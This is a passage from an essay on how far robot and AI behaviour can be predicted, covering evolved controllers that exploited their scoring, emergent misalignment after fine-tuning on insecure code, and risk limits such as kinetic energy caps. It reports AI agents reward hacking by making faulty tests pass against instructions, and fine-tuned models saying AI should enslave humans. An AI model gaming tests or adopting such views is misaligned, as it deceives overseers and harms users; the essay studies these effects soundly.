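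Pfeifer and Scheier make a similar point about body size with an example from the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon. An ant crossing a beach takes a winding path around pebbles and puddles. An ant a hundred times larger with the same reflexes would walk more or less straight, because it would no longer detect the pebbles as obstacles.

Someone who had read only the Didabots' program would probably have been surprised by the heaps, because a rule for avoiding obstacles suggests that the robots will leave the cubes alone. Someone who also had a drawing of the robot and the size of the cubes could have worked out that it would push a cube it met head-on, and with more thought might have predicted the heaps. A visitor who knew none of this might have assumed that the robots were built to tidy up, and been surprised only on reading the program. The philosopher Daniel Dennett joked at a workshop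 in 1995 that the robots were cleaning up but didn't think that was what they were doing.

It is harder to say how surprised an expert designer should have been. Pfeifer and Bongard say the heaps are no mystery, and that once the rules and sensor positions are fixed, people can easily discover such behaviour by running the robots. They also say people often ask how anyone came up with the design, since obstacle avoidance is not an obvious way to make robots gather things. The explanation may therefore have been hard to find before the experiment, even though it is simple in hindsight.

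In *New Robotics* (2005), Pfeifer, Iida and Bongard conclude, much as Nolfi does, that behaviour "cannot be completely programmed", and they are surprised by how often even roboticists ignore this. The conclusion seems right, but behaviour that can't be completely programmed can still be predictable. Anyone who wants to predict it needs to know about the robot's body and surroundings as well as its program.

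### An action and a kind of action

Even with all that information about the Didabots, nobody could have predicted which cubes would end up in which heap. Predicting that heaps would form was much easier, because it concerned a kind of action rather than a particular one.

An action is a single event at one time and place, such as a robot pushing a certain cube into a corner at ten past three. A kind of action is a class of these events, such as pushing a cube or hitting a person's foot. The programmer has to get the details right to predict an action, but to predict a kind of action she only has to say whether it will happen within a given period, or how often.

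The programmer can be well prepared for the robot to circle and still have almost no chance of predicting its exact path. Her probability of 1/4 for the circling corresponds to 2 bits of surprisal. If a million equally likely paths would count as circling, each has a probability of one in four million, or about 22 bits.

Predictions about kinds of behaviour can also stay accurate despite errors that make predictions about particular actions wrong. Suppose she simulates a thousand afternoons, then repeats them with the robot's starting position moved by a millimetre. Within a minute, the two paths for a given afternoon may be completely different. The robot may still circle the leg on about 250 afternoons in each set, because that figure depends mostly on how often crumbs collect there. However, if the family starts eating in another room, the figure will change and the old simulations will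 be misleading.

Predicting a broader kind of action is always safer, but the prediction may be useless. "The robot will touch something this afternoon" is almost certain to be true, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to leave a vase on the floor. A prediction about a kind of action can also be wrong. "The robots will avoid the cubes" was such a prediction, and the Didabots pushed the cubes into heaps. People also can't estimate how often a kind of action will happen if they haven't thought of it.

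### Closed and open settings

The philosopher Colin Allen, who co-wrote *Moral Machines*, distinguishes machines by how open their environments are in an interview in Dabringer's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010). If a machine has few options and works in a relatively closed environment, its designers may be able to anticipate the situations it will meet and specify the morally preferred action for each. Allen calls this "operational morality" because the decisions about what is acceptable remain largely with the designers.

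A machine with more autonomy in a more open environment has to detect the morally relevant features of a situation and choose among its options accordingly. Allen calls this "functional morality". He does not think a list of rules would be enough. For example, it is sometimes acceptable or even obligatory to break a sensible-sounding rule like "never borrow a tool without asking". He does not mean the two categories to be sharply separate.

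The number of possible situations helps explain his contrast. If a machine's surroundings vary in only five yes-or-no ways, there are 32 situations, and a designer could decide in a morning what the machine should do in each. With thirty such features, there are more than a billion situations, too many for anyone to work through. Discover Magazine notes that industrial robots do better than research robots only because they repeat the same task in extremely predictable surroundings. An owner who rearranges the furniture for a Roomba makes an open setting slightly more closed.

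The Didabots show that a robot's behaviour can be hard to predict even in a closed setting. Their arena held only foam cubes, walls and a few identical robots, each with a single avoidance rule, yet someone who read only the program would have expected the wrong behaviour. In a closed setting, though, engineers can easily find out what the robots do by running them. Twenty minutes in the arena revealed the heaps of cubes, and another run there would be a good guide to what the robots would do next. In an open setting, people will use a robot in many places besides the one where engineers test it.

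### What an agent's past behaviour can rule out

Engineers call the difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which people use it a distribution shift. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much an observer can predict across such a shift from past behaviour alone. The three researchers, at Google DeepMind, make assumptions that mostly favour the observer:

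1. The agent behaves as if it is guided by a world model, meaning a set of causes and effects with probabilities attached. It need not contain anything that looks like one.
2. It chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model, where utility is a score for how good an outcome is.
3. It is "grounded", which means that its model gives the correct probabilities for the results of every decision in the training environment.
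4. The observer knows those probabilities too, and can see what the agent decides, in what circumstances, and with what utility. But the observer cannot look inside the agent.

Many world models may fit everything the observer has seen. The observer can rule out a decision only if, in each of those models, some other decision is better. Bellot and colleagues call an agent "weakly predictable" if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and "strongly predictable" if only one decision is left.

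Their main example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. In training, 40 per cent of patients have a certain blood pressure. A works for all of these patients and B works for half. The AI is then used for patients who take another drug that brings everyone to that blood pressure. Nobody has seen how either treatment works in the other 60 per cent after this change, so the numbers of successes per 100 patients are:

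| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who already had that blood pressure | 40 | 20 |
| Patients whom the drug brings to it | 0 to 60 | 0 to 60 |
| Total | 40 to 100 | 20 to 80 |

A could work for up to 80 more patients than B, or up to 40 fewer. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that agree on all the training data. In one, A works for 80 patients and B for 20, so the AI chooses A. In the other, A works for 40 and B for 80, so it chooses B. The observer cannot tell which model the AI has learned.

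Past behaviour is more informative when the new condition was already common in training. Suppose 90 per cent of patients had that blood pressure, and again A worked for all of them and B for half. A would then work for between 90 and 100 patients after the change, and B for between 45 and 55. Every possible model favours A, so the observer can be sure that the AI will not choose B. In this simple case, with two decisions and outcomes that are either good or bad, the observer can rule out B exactly when

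*P*_A(*z*, good) + *P*_B(*z*, bad) > 1

where *P*_A(*z*, good) is the probability in training that a patient given A has the blood pressure *z* and a good outcome, and *P*_B(*z*, bad) is the probability that a patient given B has that blood pressure and a bad outcome. The sum is 0.6 in the original example and 1.35 in the second. When the condition fails, there are always two models that fit the data and lead to different choices, so a cleverer analysis of the same data would not help.

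In both cases, the observer knew exactly what would change. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that is told only that certain variables will differ in some way, such as the patients' characteristics at another hospital. They prove that in this case the observer cannot rule out any decision in any situation, whatever the training data were. More data from the same hospital would not help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows all the probabilities there.

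Partial information about the shift helps, though not always enough. If the observer and the AI learn that 90 per cent of the new patients have that blood pressure, the observer can conclude that A falls behind B by at most 55 percentage points, but still cannot rule out either treatment. Experience of several environments also narrows the range of possible models, while weaker assumptions widen it. For example, the AI may have learned to pursue a goal that differs from the utility the observer measures. If nobody knows how the two are related, the observer again cannot rule anything out.

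This strong result applies to a particular kind of observer, not to a programmer who can read the controller and see that its last line limits the robot's speed. It also doesn't mean that all decisions are equally likely after an unspecified shift, since it concerns only what an observer can rule out with certainty. Engineers also usually know something about the shift. The maker of a household robot, for example, may not know whose home it will enter, but can safely assume that the home will have floors and furniture. The practical lesson seems to be that engineers learn more from testing a robot in different places, and from examining how it works, than from endlessly repeating tests in one place.

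### Trained robots in unfamiliar homes

Many new robot controllers are large neural networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Developers now often test them in unfamiliar surroundings. The "unseen" tests in *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) use a robot, workspace or arrangement of objects that was not in the data used to adapt the controller. *SWAM* (2026) compares several controllers on 50 simulated tasks, each with an easy version in clean scenes and a hard version in more varied ones.

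| Controller and test | Success in familiar or easy conditions | Success in unfamiliar or hard conditions |
|---|---|---|
| RhinoVLA, real-robot tasks | 58% | 24% |
| RhinoVLA, folding a towel | 67% | 43% |
| SWAM, simulated tasks | 88.1% | 61.6% |
| OpenWAM, the same simulated tasks | 89.3% | 48.7% |

The two simulated results are the most useful for judging predictability. SWAM and OpenWAM did about equally well in the easy tests, with OpenWAM slightly ahead, but SWAM did better by almost 13 percentage points in the hard tests. Anyone who had seen only the easy tests would not have expected that gap. The two models of the medical AI also behaved similarly in one setting but differed in an important way in another.

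The effect of unfamiliar surroundings also depends on what is unfamiliar. In *MobileManiBench* (2026), a controller for robots that move around and handle objects succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time with familiar objects in new scenes, and 39.2 per cent with new objects in familiar scenes. When both were new, it succeeded 28.2 per cent of the time.

Some controllers do well outside their training conditions. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) gives its controller an average success rate of 87.5 per cent on four such tasks. An older controller, π0.5, averaged 37.5 per cent on them and succeeded only once in ten attempts at stacking bowls according to left and right. In *RoboChallenge* (2025), π0.5 had the best average of the controllers tested on real robots, 43.7 per cent. An average like this is a poor guide to whether a robot can do a particular job, because π0.5's results ranged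 from 90 per cent for putting shoes on a rack to zero for arranging paper cups.

The most direct evidence about homes comes from the Californian company Figure. In September 2026 it rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its humanoid robots do housework there, such as tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. The company's chief executive said the robots did this "without any new training" (Adcock, 2026). *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that a trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole task.

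The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 per cent, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). A controller trained for the same tasks on the same hardware, but without Figure's large dataset of human behaviour, succeeded in only 9 per cent. The robots therefore did not need to be familiar with a particular home, and much of their success came from broad experience of other places. This fits Bellot and colleagues' conclusion that experience of more environments makes an agent more predictable, although Figure measured success, not predictability.

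爱范儿 also reports that performance improved predictably as Figure added more of this data. Engineers could therefore roughly estimate a new controller's overall success rate before testing it, but they could not predict which beds it would fail to make. A movement the robot has practised can fail because of the height of the bed, the gap beside the wall or the way a corner of the duvet hangs.

A household whose home and chores resemble those in the test can expect the robot to leave about four jobs in nine unfinished. The household cannot tell from the success rate whether the robot will stop beside the unmade bed or pull the lamp down with the duvet.

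## What designers of evolved and trained systems failed to foresee

People who evolve or train controllers are often surprised by the results, even when they wrote the search program themselves. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects such stories from researchers who evolve programs, simulated creatures and robot controllers. It defines surprise as "observing an outcome that significantly differs from expectations", whether those expectations come from intuition, past experience or a theoretical model. Readers can test each story by asking what the designers expected, what happened, and whether someone with other knowledge could have predicted it.

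### Robots that found another way to do the job

Antoine Cully and his colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage such as a broken leg. They first evolved a large collection of gaits in simulation, so that the damaged robot could quickly try alternatives. To get variety, they sorted the gaits by the fraction of time that each foot touched the ground, and searched for the fastest gait for every combination of the six fractions. The team thought that no gait could have all six fractions at zero, but the search found one in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air.

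The team had assumed that if no foot touched the ground, nothing did. Someone who looked at a drawing of the legs and asked what else could reach the floor might have thought of the elbows. It would have been harder to predict, without running the search, that the robot could turn itself over and then move forward. Strictly speaking, anyone who considers an outcome impossible gives it a probability of zero, which makes its surprisal infinite. That is a good reason to assign a small probability to outcomes that merely seem impossible.

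Ecarlat and colleagues evolved ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close on command, and expected the arm to push the box around clumsily. Instead, the search found movements that knocked the gripper against the box so that its fingers were forced open and then gripped the box firmly. The fingers could still move when something pushed them, and a mechanic who knew how much force they could resist might have warned the team.

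Moriarty and Miikkulainen were similarly surprised in 1996, when a simulated robot arm took five times as long as before to evolve the ability to reach a target. They watched the arm and discovered that a bug had disabled its main motor. The arm was slowly turning its elbow away from the target and then whipping it back, so that inertia turned the whole robot. If they had known about the motor, they would probably have been surprised that the arm succeeded at all.

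Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici worked with physical robots that had two wheels and two light sensors. Valentino Braitenberg had described a simple way to make such a robot drive towards a lamp, by connecting each sensor to the wheel on the opposite side. If the lamp is on the left, the right wheel turns faster and the robot turns left. Watson and Ficici let evolution set the strength of the connections, to see whether it would arrive at this design. The robots reached the lamp, but some reversed into it and others spun towards it in loops.

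The researchers later found that a very large share of possible settings produced spinning, while Braitenberg's design needed finely balanced ones. If, to use invented figures, one setting in three made a robot spin and one in a thousand gave Braitenberg's movement, a hundred random settings would include about 33 spinners and, nine times out of ten, no robot of Braitenberg's kind. Watson and Ficici could have learned this by trying random settings before they evolved anything. Spinning, though unexpected, was in some ways the better solution, because it kept working at higher speeds and was less affected by differences between individual robots.

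### A circuit that worked as a radio

Sometimes the missing knowledge concerns the room. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Layzell built a board on which a computer could connect ten transistors through programmable switches and test each circuit in hardware. Random transistor circuits hardly ever oscillate, so rewarding oscillation alone gave the search nothing to start from. He therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was only noise. The score was

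fitness = *a* + *k* (*f*_min / *f*_max) (*f*_target − |*f*_target − *f*|)

where *a* is the average strength of the output, *f* its average frequency, *f*_min and *f*_max the lowest and highest frequencies in 20 samples, and *k* a constant. The second part of the formula rewards a frequency that is steady and close to the target. If *f* was 60 hertz or less, the score was simply *a*.

Half of the twenty runs produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that they did not oscillate stably. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, with tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial. The signals stayed steady enough during each two-millisecond test to produce a good score.

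Layzell designed the formula to reward amplified noise, so he could have predicted that some circuits would score well by amplifying something. A radio engineer might have guessed that it would be radio signals. A simulation would probably not have helped, since it would contain no radio signals unless someone had thought to include them. Even the successful oscillators failed to oscillate in a simulation that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected to find. Some of the physical circuits stopped oscillating when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

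Lehman and colleagues describe a related circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower one. The circuit did this perfectly. Thompson then disabled the parts not connected to the main circuit, expecting no effect, but the circuit performed worse. Ronald and Sipper would call this "unsurprising surprise", because Thompson expected the circuit to work but could not have explained how.

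### How the stories were chosen

In three more cases from the collection, which all took place in simulation, the missing knowledge is easy to identify.

| Goal | What the designers expected | What happened | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatures that move quickly over the ground | Limbs or snake-like movement | Tall, rigid bodies that fell over | Knowing that a tall body gains speed by falling |
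| Software that brakes a landing aircraft | Slow improvement over many generations | Near-perfect scores almost at once, because an enormous force overflowed and counted as zero | Knowing how the simulator stored large numbers |
| Neural networks that learn which foods are poisonous | Networks that learn about each food | Networks that ignored the food and ate every second item | Noticing that food and poison always alternated |

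Lehman and colleagues explain such surprises partly by Turing's 1936 result on the halting problem, but these cases seem to have a simpler explanation. The experimenters had created the alternating pattern of food and poison themselves, and a colleague who read the schedule could have pointed it out. However, the crucial fact is easy to name once we know the outcome, and Lehman and colleagues ask readers to allow for hindsight bias. Even a mechanic or radio engineer with the right knowledge might not have thought to use it.

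"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" is, in its own words, a "greatest hits" collection of 32 anecdotes, chosen from 90 that researchers submitted after a call on the field's mailing lists. Nobody submits a story about a search that did what everyone expected, so the number of submissions doesn't show how common surprises are. If only one experiment in a hundred surprised anyone, a field that had run 9,000 experiments could still supply 90 stories.

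Lehman and colleagues do not answer this objection directly. They stress that the accounts are first-hand and fact-checked, which makes the stories more credible but does not show that they are typical. They also argue that the number and variety of the cases suggest that surprise is common, which would be more convincing if we knew how many experiments the contributors had run. Their proposal to survey how often researchers are surprised is more useful, although the survey would depend on self-reports.

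Published papers underreport surprises. When a search exploits a bug, researchers usually fix the bug, run the experiment again and report only the final version. Anyone who relied on those papers would think evolution is more predictable than it is. The collection helps to correct that impression, but it overrepresents surprises, so neither source shows how often they occur.

### Training on insecure code

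Researchers recorded their colleagues' expectations more carefully for a surprise involving language models. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues took models that normally behaved helpfully and fine-tuned them, giving them a small amount of extra training on a narrow set of examples. In each example, a user asked for code and the reply contained an undisclosed security flaw. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to behave badly on unrelated subjects. They gave malicious advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, one model listed leading Nazis. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with the goals or values people want a system to follow.

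The models still gave acceptable answers some of the time. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans describes experiments that narrowed down the cause. The misalignment disappeared when the training examples contained secure code, and mostly disappeared when the user in the examples asked for flawed code to study in a computer security class. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to cause the misalignment. It also mattered that the replies hid them from someone who hadn't asked for them.

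Betley's team found the effect by accident, according to *On Emergent Misalignment*. The team had trained the models for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own learned behaviour. When the researchers asked these models how well they were aligned with human values, the models gave themselves low scores, so the researchers checked whether the scores were accurate.

Before publishing, the team asked other researchers, who did not know the findings, to rate how surprising each result on a long list would be. The list mixed the real results with other plausible ones. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans calls this a "little survey", and a rating of surprise is less exact than a probability. But the ratings are much better evidence than the comments of a number of people on social media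 who claimed after publication that they had expected the result all along.

One commentator, Colin Fraser, had predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. He was still surprised when a model trained on faulty code praised Nazis. His prediction was right, but it was too broad to suggest that specific behaviour.

### Explaining and forecasting the effect

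Evans tentatively suggests that fine-tuning changes the character a model plays. An assistant that is honest about everything except Python code, where it secretly harms the user, would have few parallels in the text the model first learned from. A generally malicious assistant is more familiar, so the model is more likely to settle on that. In support, he mentions that OpenAI researchers found internal features linked to bad characters in models with this problem.

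Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They argue that the original model already contains enough information to predict where the misbehaviour will appear. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the training examples through the original model, record the activity in one of its middle layers as a list of numbers, and average these lists to find a central point.
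2. Do the same for 822 test prompts and measure how far each lies from that point.
3. Fine-tune the model, let it answer the prompts, and have another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for evil.

Prompts closer to the training examples tended to get more evil answers. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, distance from those examples had an average rank correlation of −0.73 with how evil the answers were, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out differences between single answers.

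This is good evidence that the effect follows a pattern, but not that researchers could have foreseen it in 2025. Li and colleagues already knew the effect existed and chose prompts that a model could answer in an evil way. Once researchers suspect a problem, they can use this measure to identify the prompts most at risk.

The effect is also less general than the first reports might suggest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping the training early avoided it in most cases. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), however, lists experiments in which harmless or unrelated training data produced it. Someone who learned from the 2025 result to expect the effect from malicious data alone would have predicted it in some cases where it did not occur and missed it in others where it did.

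*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests how well forecasters can predict such effects before training. Each of its more than 5,000 questions names a model, a set of training data and a fault, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The forecaster estimates the probability that the training will make that fault significantly more common. The researchers determined the right answers by training the models and giving them multiple-choice tests.

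One measure is how often the forecaster gave a higher probability to a random case in which the fault increased than to a random case in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecaster scores 1. Leading language models, when simply asked for a forecast, scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast the results of their own training scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

A more structured method scored 0.80. A language model studies the training data and rates how strongly and how broadly the data encourages bad behaviour. A formula then combines those ratings with how often the fault appeared in earlier cases and how prone the model being trained already was to it. Chen and colleagues tested the method on new data and on stronger models than those used to develop it.

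The fault increased in only about 22 per cent of the test cases, a rate that a collection of anecdotes can't provide. Always predicting "no increase" would therefore have been right 78 per cent of the time, and giving every case a probability of 22 per cent would have produced an average squared error of 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17. The structured method's error was 0.134, roughly a fifth lower, so it helped but left a good deal of uncertainty. The questions also covered only 16 faults that the researchers had already thought of, so the forecasts couldn't warn about faults nobody had asked about, such as Nazi dinner guests.

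### Cheating that spread between AI agents

A model may also behave differently when it can see what other models do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, which were language models that could read files, write code and run tests. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade any trick to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

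Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Only 7 per cent of its agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 per cent cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. An engineer who had tested only single agents would have had little reason to expect this.

Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, in which each saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and the system labelled nothing as accepted. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Copying probably explains much of this gap, but perhaps not all. Vaid chose the first cheater but not the later ones, so agents with cheating neighbours may have differed from the rest in other ways. For example, honest agents posted warnings in some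 networks, which would have made both an agent and its neighbours less likely to cheat. The problem also mattered, since all 3,055 agents that worked on a second one followed the rule.

Unlike most of the researchers in the evolution stories, Vaid wrote predictions down first. Before each experiment, Vaid recorded the design, the main outcome and a range for each expected result. Research on how people follow a group suggested two predictions:

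- Agents would copy a cheat mainly because the system had accepted it. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent.
- A warning from an honest agent would help least after the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 82 per cent of agents still cheated if the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 per cent if it had no label.

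Both predictions were right about the direction of the effect. The article does not report how many results fell within the ranges set beforehand, so it is less clear how well Vaid predicted the size of the effect.

Other findings fit the theory less well. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected, perhaps because the record showed them a method that worked. In the first team experiment, a third of the agents cheated before there was any cheat to copy. A later experiment traced this to one ordinary sentence in the instructions that would have been easy to overlook. It told agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents working in teams without it.

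The results also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat, so a forecast of its behaviour based on gpt-5.6-luna would have been completely wrong.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but cheating can also start on its own. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind trial in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems. One agent found a way to exploit a flaw in the scoring system, and the trick spread through a shared library and then through messages. Other agents objected, also without outside intervention.

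### What a failed expectation proves

These cases show only that the designers of evolved and trained systems did not expect the behaviour. Someone with other knowledge might have predicted it, since an expert on evolutionary search may know little about aerials or the strength of a gripper's fingers. Many designers also had only a general expectation and never tried to forecast what the system would do.

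Repeated failures by people who seriously tried to predict the behaviour would be better evidence that it is unpredictable, but even those can mislead. Chen and colleagues asked 17 leading language models to forecast the effects of fine-tuning, and the best did only moderately better than chance. The study's structured method, used before the training took place, then made much better forecasts, largely by examining the training data more systematically. Without that second result, the effects might have seemed almost unpredictable.

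The cases refute some claims about control. Roger Gay argued that developers keep control of a learning robot because they write the fitness function. Layzell wrote his own fitness function, and it gave high scores to circuits that did not do what he wanted. One such case, even if it was chosen because it was striking, is enough to show that the person who writes a fitness function may not know what it will reward.

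How the cases were selected matters when they are used to estimate how often experts are wrong. A fair estimate would need predictions recorded in advance, including the unremarkable ones that came true. Chen and colleagues' questions and Vaid's recorded predictions come closer to this than any collection of anecdotes, but both concern language models rather than robots.

Surprises also change what later designers can expect. Lehman and colleagues think that most surprises in their field probably arise because researchers reward something other than what they meant to reward. They advise designers to look for ways a system could exploit the set-up, and report that experienced researchers get better at anticipating these exploits, though new simulations still surprise them. The next team to score a walking robot by its foot contacts may not foresee that it could walk on its elbows, but they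 can expect some controllers to score well in unintended ways.

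## Can risks be predicted when individual actions cannot?

To make a robot safe, engineers need to know what harm it could do and roughly how often, which is a different task from predicting its movements.

### From kinds of harm to risks

In safety engineering, a hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a moving mass or a hot surface, and a risk is a kind of harm together with its probability and severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar definition of risk from ISO/IEC Guide 51, on which many international product safety standards are based. It also cites Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 definition, which consists of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Neither definition includes the time or place of a particular accident.

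This leads to a short argument:

1. A risk concerns a kind of harm, such as a bruised foot, and not one event at one time and place.
2. People can often foresee that a kind of event will happen, and roughly how often, without foreseeing any instance of it.
3. So an engineer who cannot predict a robot's individual actions may still be able to predict its risks.

Suppose a cleaning robot runs for an hour a day, and in any given second it has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a foot. Anyone who predicted a collision at a particular second would almost certainly be wrong. But a year of cleaning contains 1,314,000 seconds, and if they are independent, the probability of at least one collision is

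1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,314,000 ≈ 0.73

The engineer should therefore bet against a collision in every single second and bet on one in the course of the year.

The argument shows only that not knowing what the robot will do need not stop her from knowing its risks. She still has to think of the possibility that it will hit someone's foot, work out how hard it would hit, and get the one-in-a-million figure from tests.

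### From "not everything" to "nothing"

People often reason in the opposite direction. Nobody can foresee everything a robot will do, they argue, so nobody can foresee the harm it will do. If *F*(*x*) means that someone can foresee the event *x*, this argument starts from

not (for every *x*, *F*(*x*))

and ends with

for every *x*, not *F*(*x*)

Being unable to foresee every event does not mean that people can foresee none. The parents of a toddler cannot list every way she might hurt herself, but they can foresee a fall down the stairs and put up a gate.

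Few people would accept the inference in that form. It also doesn't follow that nobody can foresee the harms that matter, although this version is more tempting. That conclusion would hold only if the important harms were among the unforeseeable ones, and anyone who believes they are needs to give a reason.

Bekey, who co-wrote the 2008 study for the US Office of Naval Research, comes close to this version in *Robots and Ethics*, a 2010 interview. He looks ahead 20 to 40 years to robots with nearly human intelligence. He says, reasonably, that we will not be able to predict all their possible unethical actions, just as Microsoft cannot predict every malfunction of a new operating system before its release. He expects engineers to patch the robots afterwards because the engineers will be "unable to foresee all the possible problems". Two sentences later he concludes that "we cannot predict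 the main challenges" of introducing new robots.

Bekey's own predictions count against that conclusion. Earlier in the interview he names three major challenges for robotics: communication between robots and people, a rudimentary self-awareness, and ethical behaviour. He expects robots to displace low-skilled workers, who will need retraining. He wonders whether a household robot might mistake a parent's punishment of a child for violence and hurt the parent, or fail to defend its owner because its program forbids injuring anyone. He cannot say when or where any of this will happen, but a manufacturer could start work on all of it. Similarly, Microsoft's engineers cannot list an operating system's bugs in advance, but they know that a crash may destroy unsaved work, and saving automatically limits the loss whichever bug causes the crash.

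Bekey also says that manufacturers put fences around industrial robots only after one in Japan malfunctioned and killed a worker. He suspects that many protections for household robots will also come only after serious damage. But a heavy metal arm that swings through a space where people work is an obvious hazard. If the fences came late, it was probably because nobody acted on the hazard, not because nobody could have foreseen it. Bekey mentions cost, tradition and competition as pressures on designers. His example is good evidence that people neglect foreseeable risks, which is a different problem from being unable to predict them.

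A better argument for his pessimism, which he does not make, is that some kinds of harm are far larger than others. Suppose a manufacturer foresees nine of the ten kinds of harm its robots cause. Each of those nine costs customers a total of £1,000 a year, but the tenth costs them £1 million. The manufacturer has foreseen 90 per cent of the kinds of harm but less than 1 per cent of the damage. After more than a century of lift accidents, it is unlikely that anything so large is missing from the list of harms lifts cause, but nobody can be as sure about a new sort of robot.

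### Limits that hold whatever the robot does

Engineers can reduce harm without listing a robot's actions at all, by limiting what any action could do. The kinetic energy of a moving robot is

*E* = ½*mv*²

where *m* is its mass in kilograms, *v* its speed in metres per second and *E* its energy in joules. A 4-kilogram cleaner moving at 0.3 metres per second has ½ × 4 × 0.3² = 0.18 joules. An 80-kilogram humanoid walking at 1.5 metres per second has ½ × 80 × 1.5² = 90 joules, or 500 times as much. The cleaner's energy is that of a 100-gram apple dropped from 18 centimetres, and the humanoid's is that of a 5-kilogram dumbbell dropped from 1.8 metres.

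The cleaner's maximum collision energy can be calculated without reading its program. The robot weighs 4 kilograms, so if its motors cannot drive it faster than 0.3 metres per second, it cannot carry more than 0.18 joules into a collision on a level floor. This limit holds for all 2⁹⁰⁰ sequences of turns that it might make in an hour, whether it circles a table leg, follows a wall or does something no one has ever seen.

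The level floor is an important condition. If the robot drove off the edge of a landing and fell 2.5 metres, it would hit the ground, or a person standing there, with about 98 joules, more than the humanoid has when walking. The humanoid could also topple over, which could release about 700 joules if its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor. An engineer calculating such a limit has to consider every way the machine could gain energy.

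Speed is usually the best thing to limit, because halving it cuts the energy to a quarter, while halving the mass only halves the energy. Stopping distance also matters, because the average force is the energy divided by that distance. Stopping over 1 centimetre gives 18 newtons for the cleaner and 9,000 for the humanoid. Padding that let the humanoid stop over 5 centimetres would reduce its average force to 1,800 newtons.

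A slow robot can still trap someone's hand against a wall and keep pushing, so engineers also limit the force of its motors, for example with a clutch that slips. Limits on reach keep a machine away from anything it could damage. A factory does not have to predict how an industrial arm will move inside its fence, as long as nobody goes in. Limits on permitted actions remove some options altogether, so a cleaning robot without a gripper cannot turn on the oven. Software could stop a humanoid with hands from touching the oven controls, but this protection is weaker because the software may fail to recognise them.

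Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, uses "damage potential" to mean the damage a failing system could do before a human operator could correct it. This depends on the task, the surroundings and the time between failure and correction. For a weapon, it also depends on how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. An intercontinental bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs has a much higher damage potential than a small drone with a pistol, and we can know this without predicting what either would attack.

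The same reasoning applies to a robot cleaner with a sharp stone stuck underneath. At 0.3 metres per second, it scratches 3 metres of parquet if its owner notices within ten seconds, and up to 2,160 metres if she comes home two hours later. Scharre adds that identical systems usually share the same software flaws, so militaries should total the potential damage from all weapons of one type operating at once. A manufacturer that sends a faulty update to 100,000 cleaners has a similar problem.

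A motor's top speed limits a robot whether or not anyone is paying attention, but the power to intervene helps only if a person notices the problem and understands it. Scharre argues that a steering wheel gives an inattentive passenger in a self-driving car at motorway speed only an illusion of control. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a US Patriot air-defence battery mistook a British Tornado aircraft for a missile. The battery needed human approval to fire, but the operator trusted the identification and approved the launch, which killed the Tornado's crew.

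### A hazard analysis of the cleaning robot

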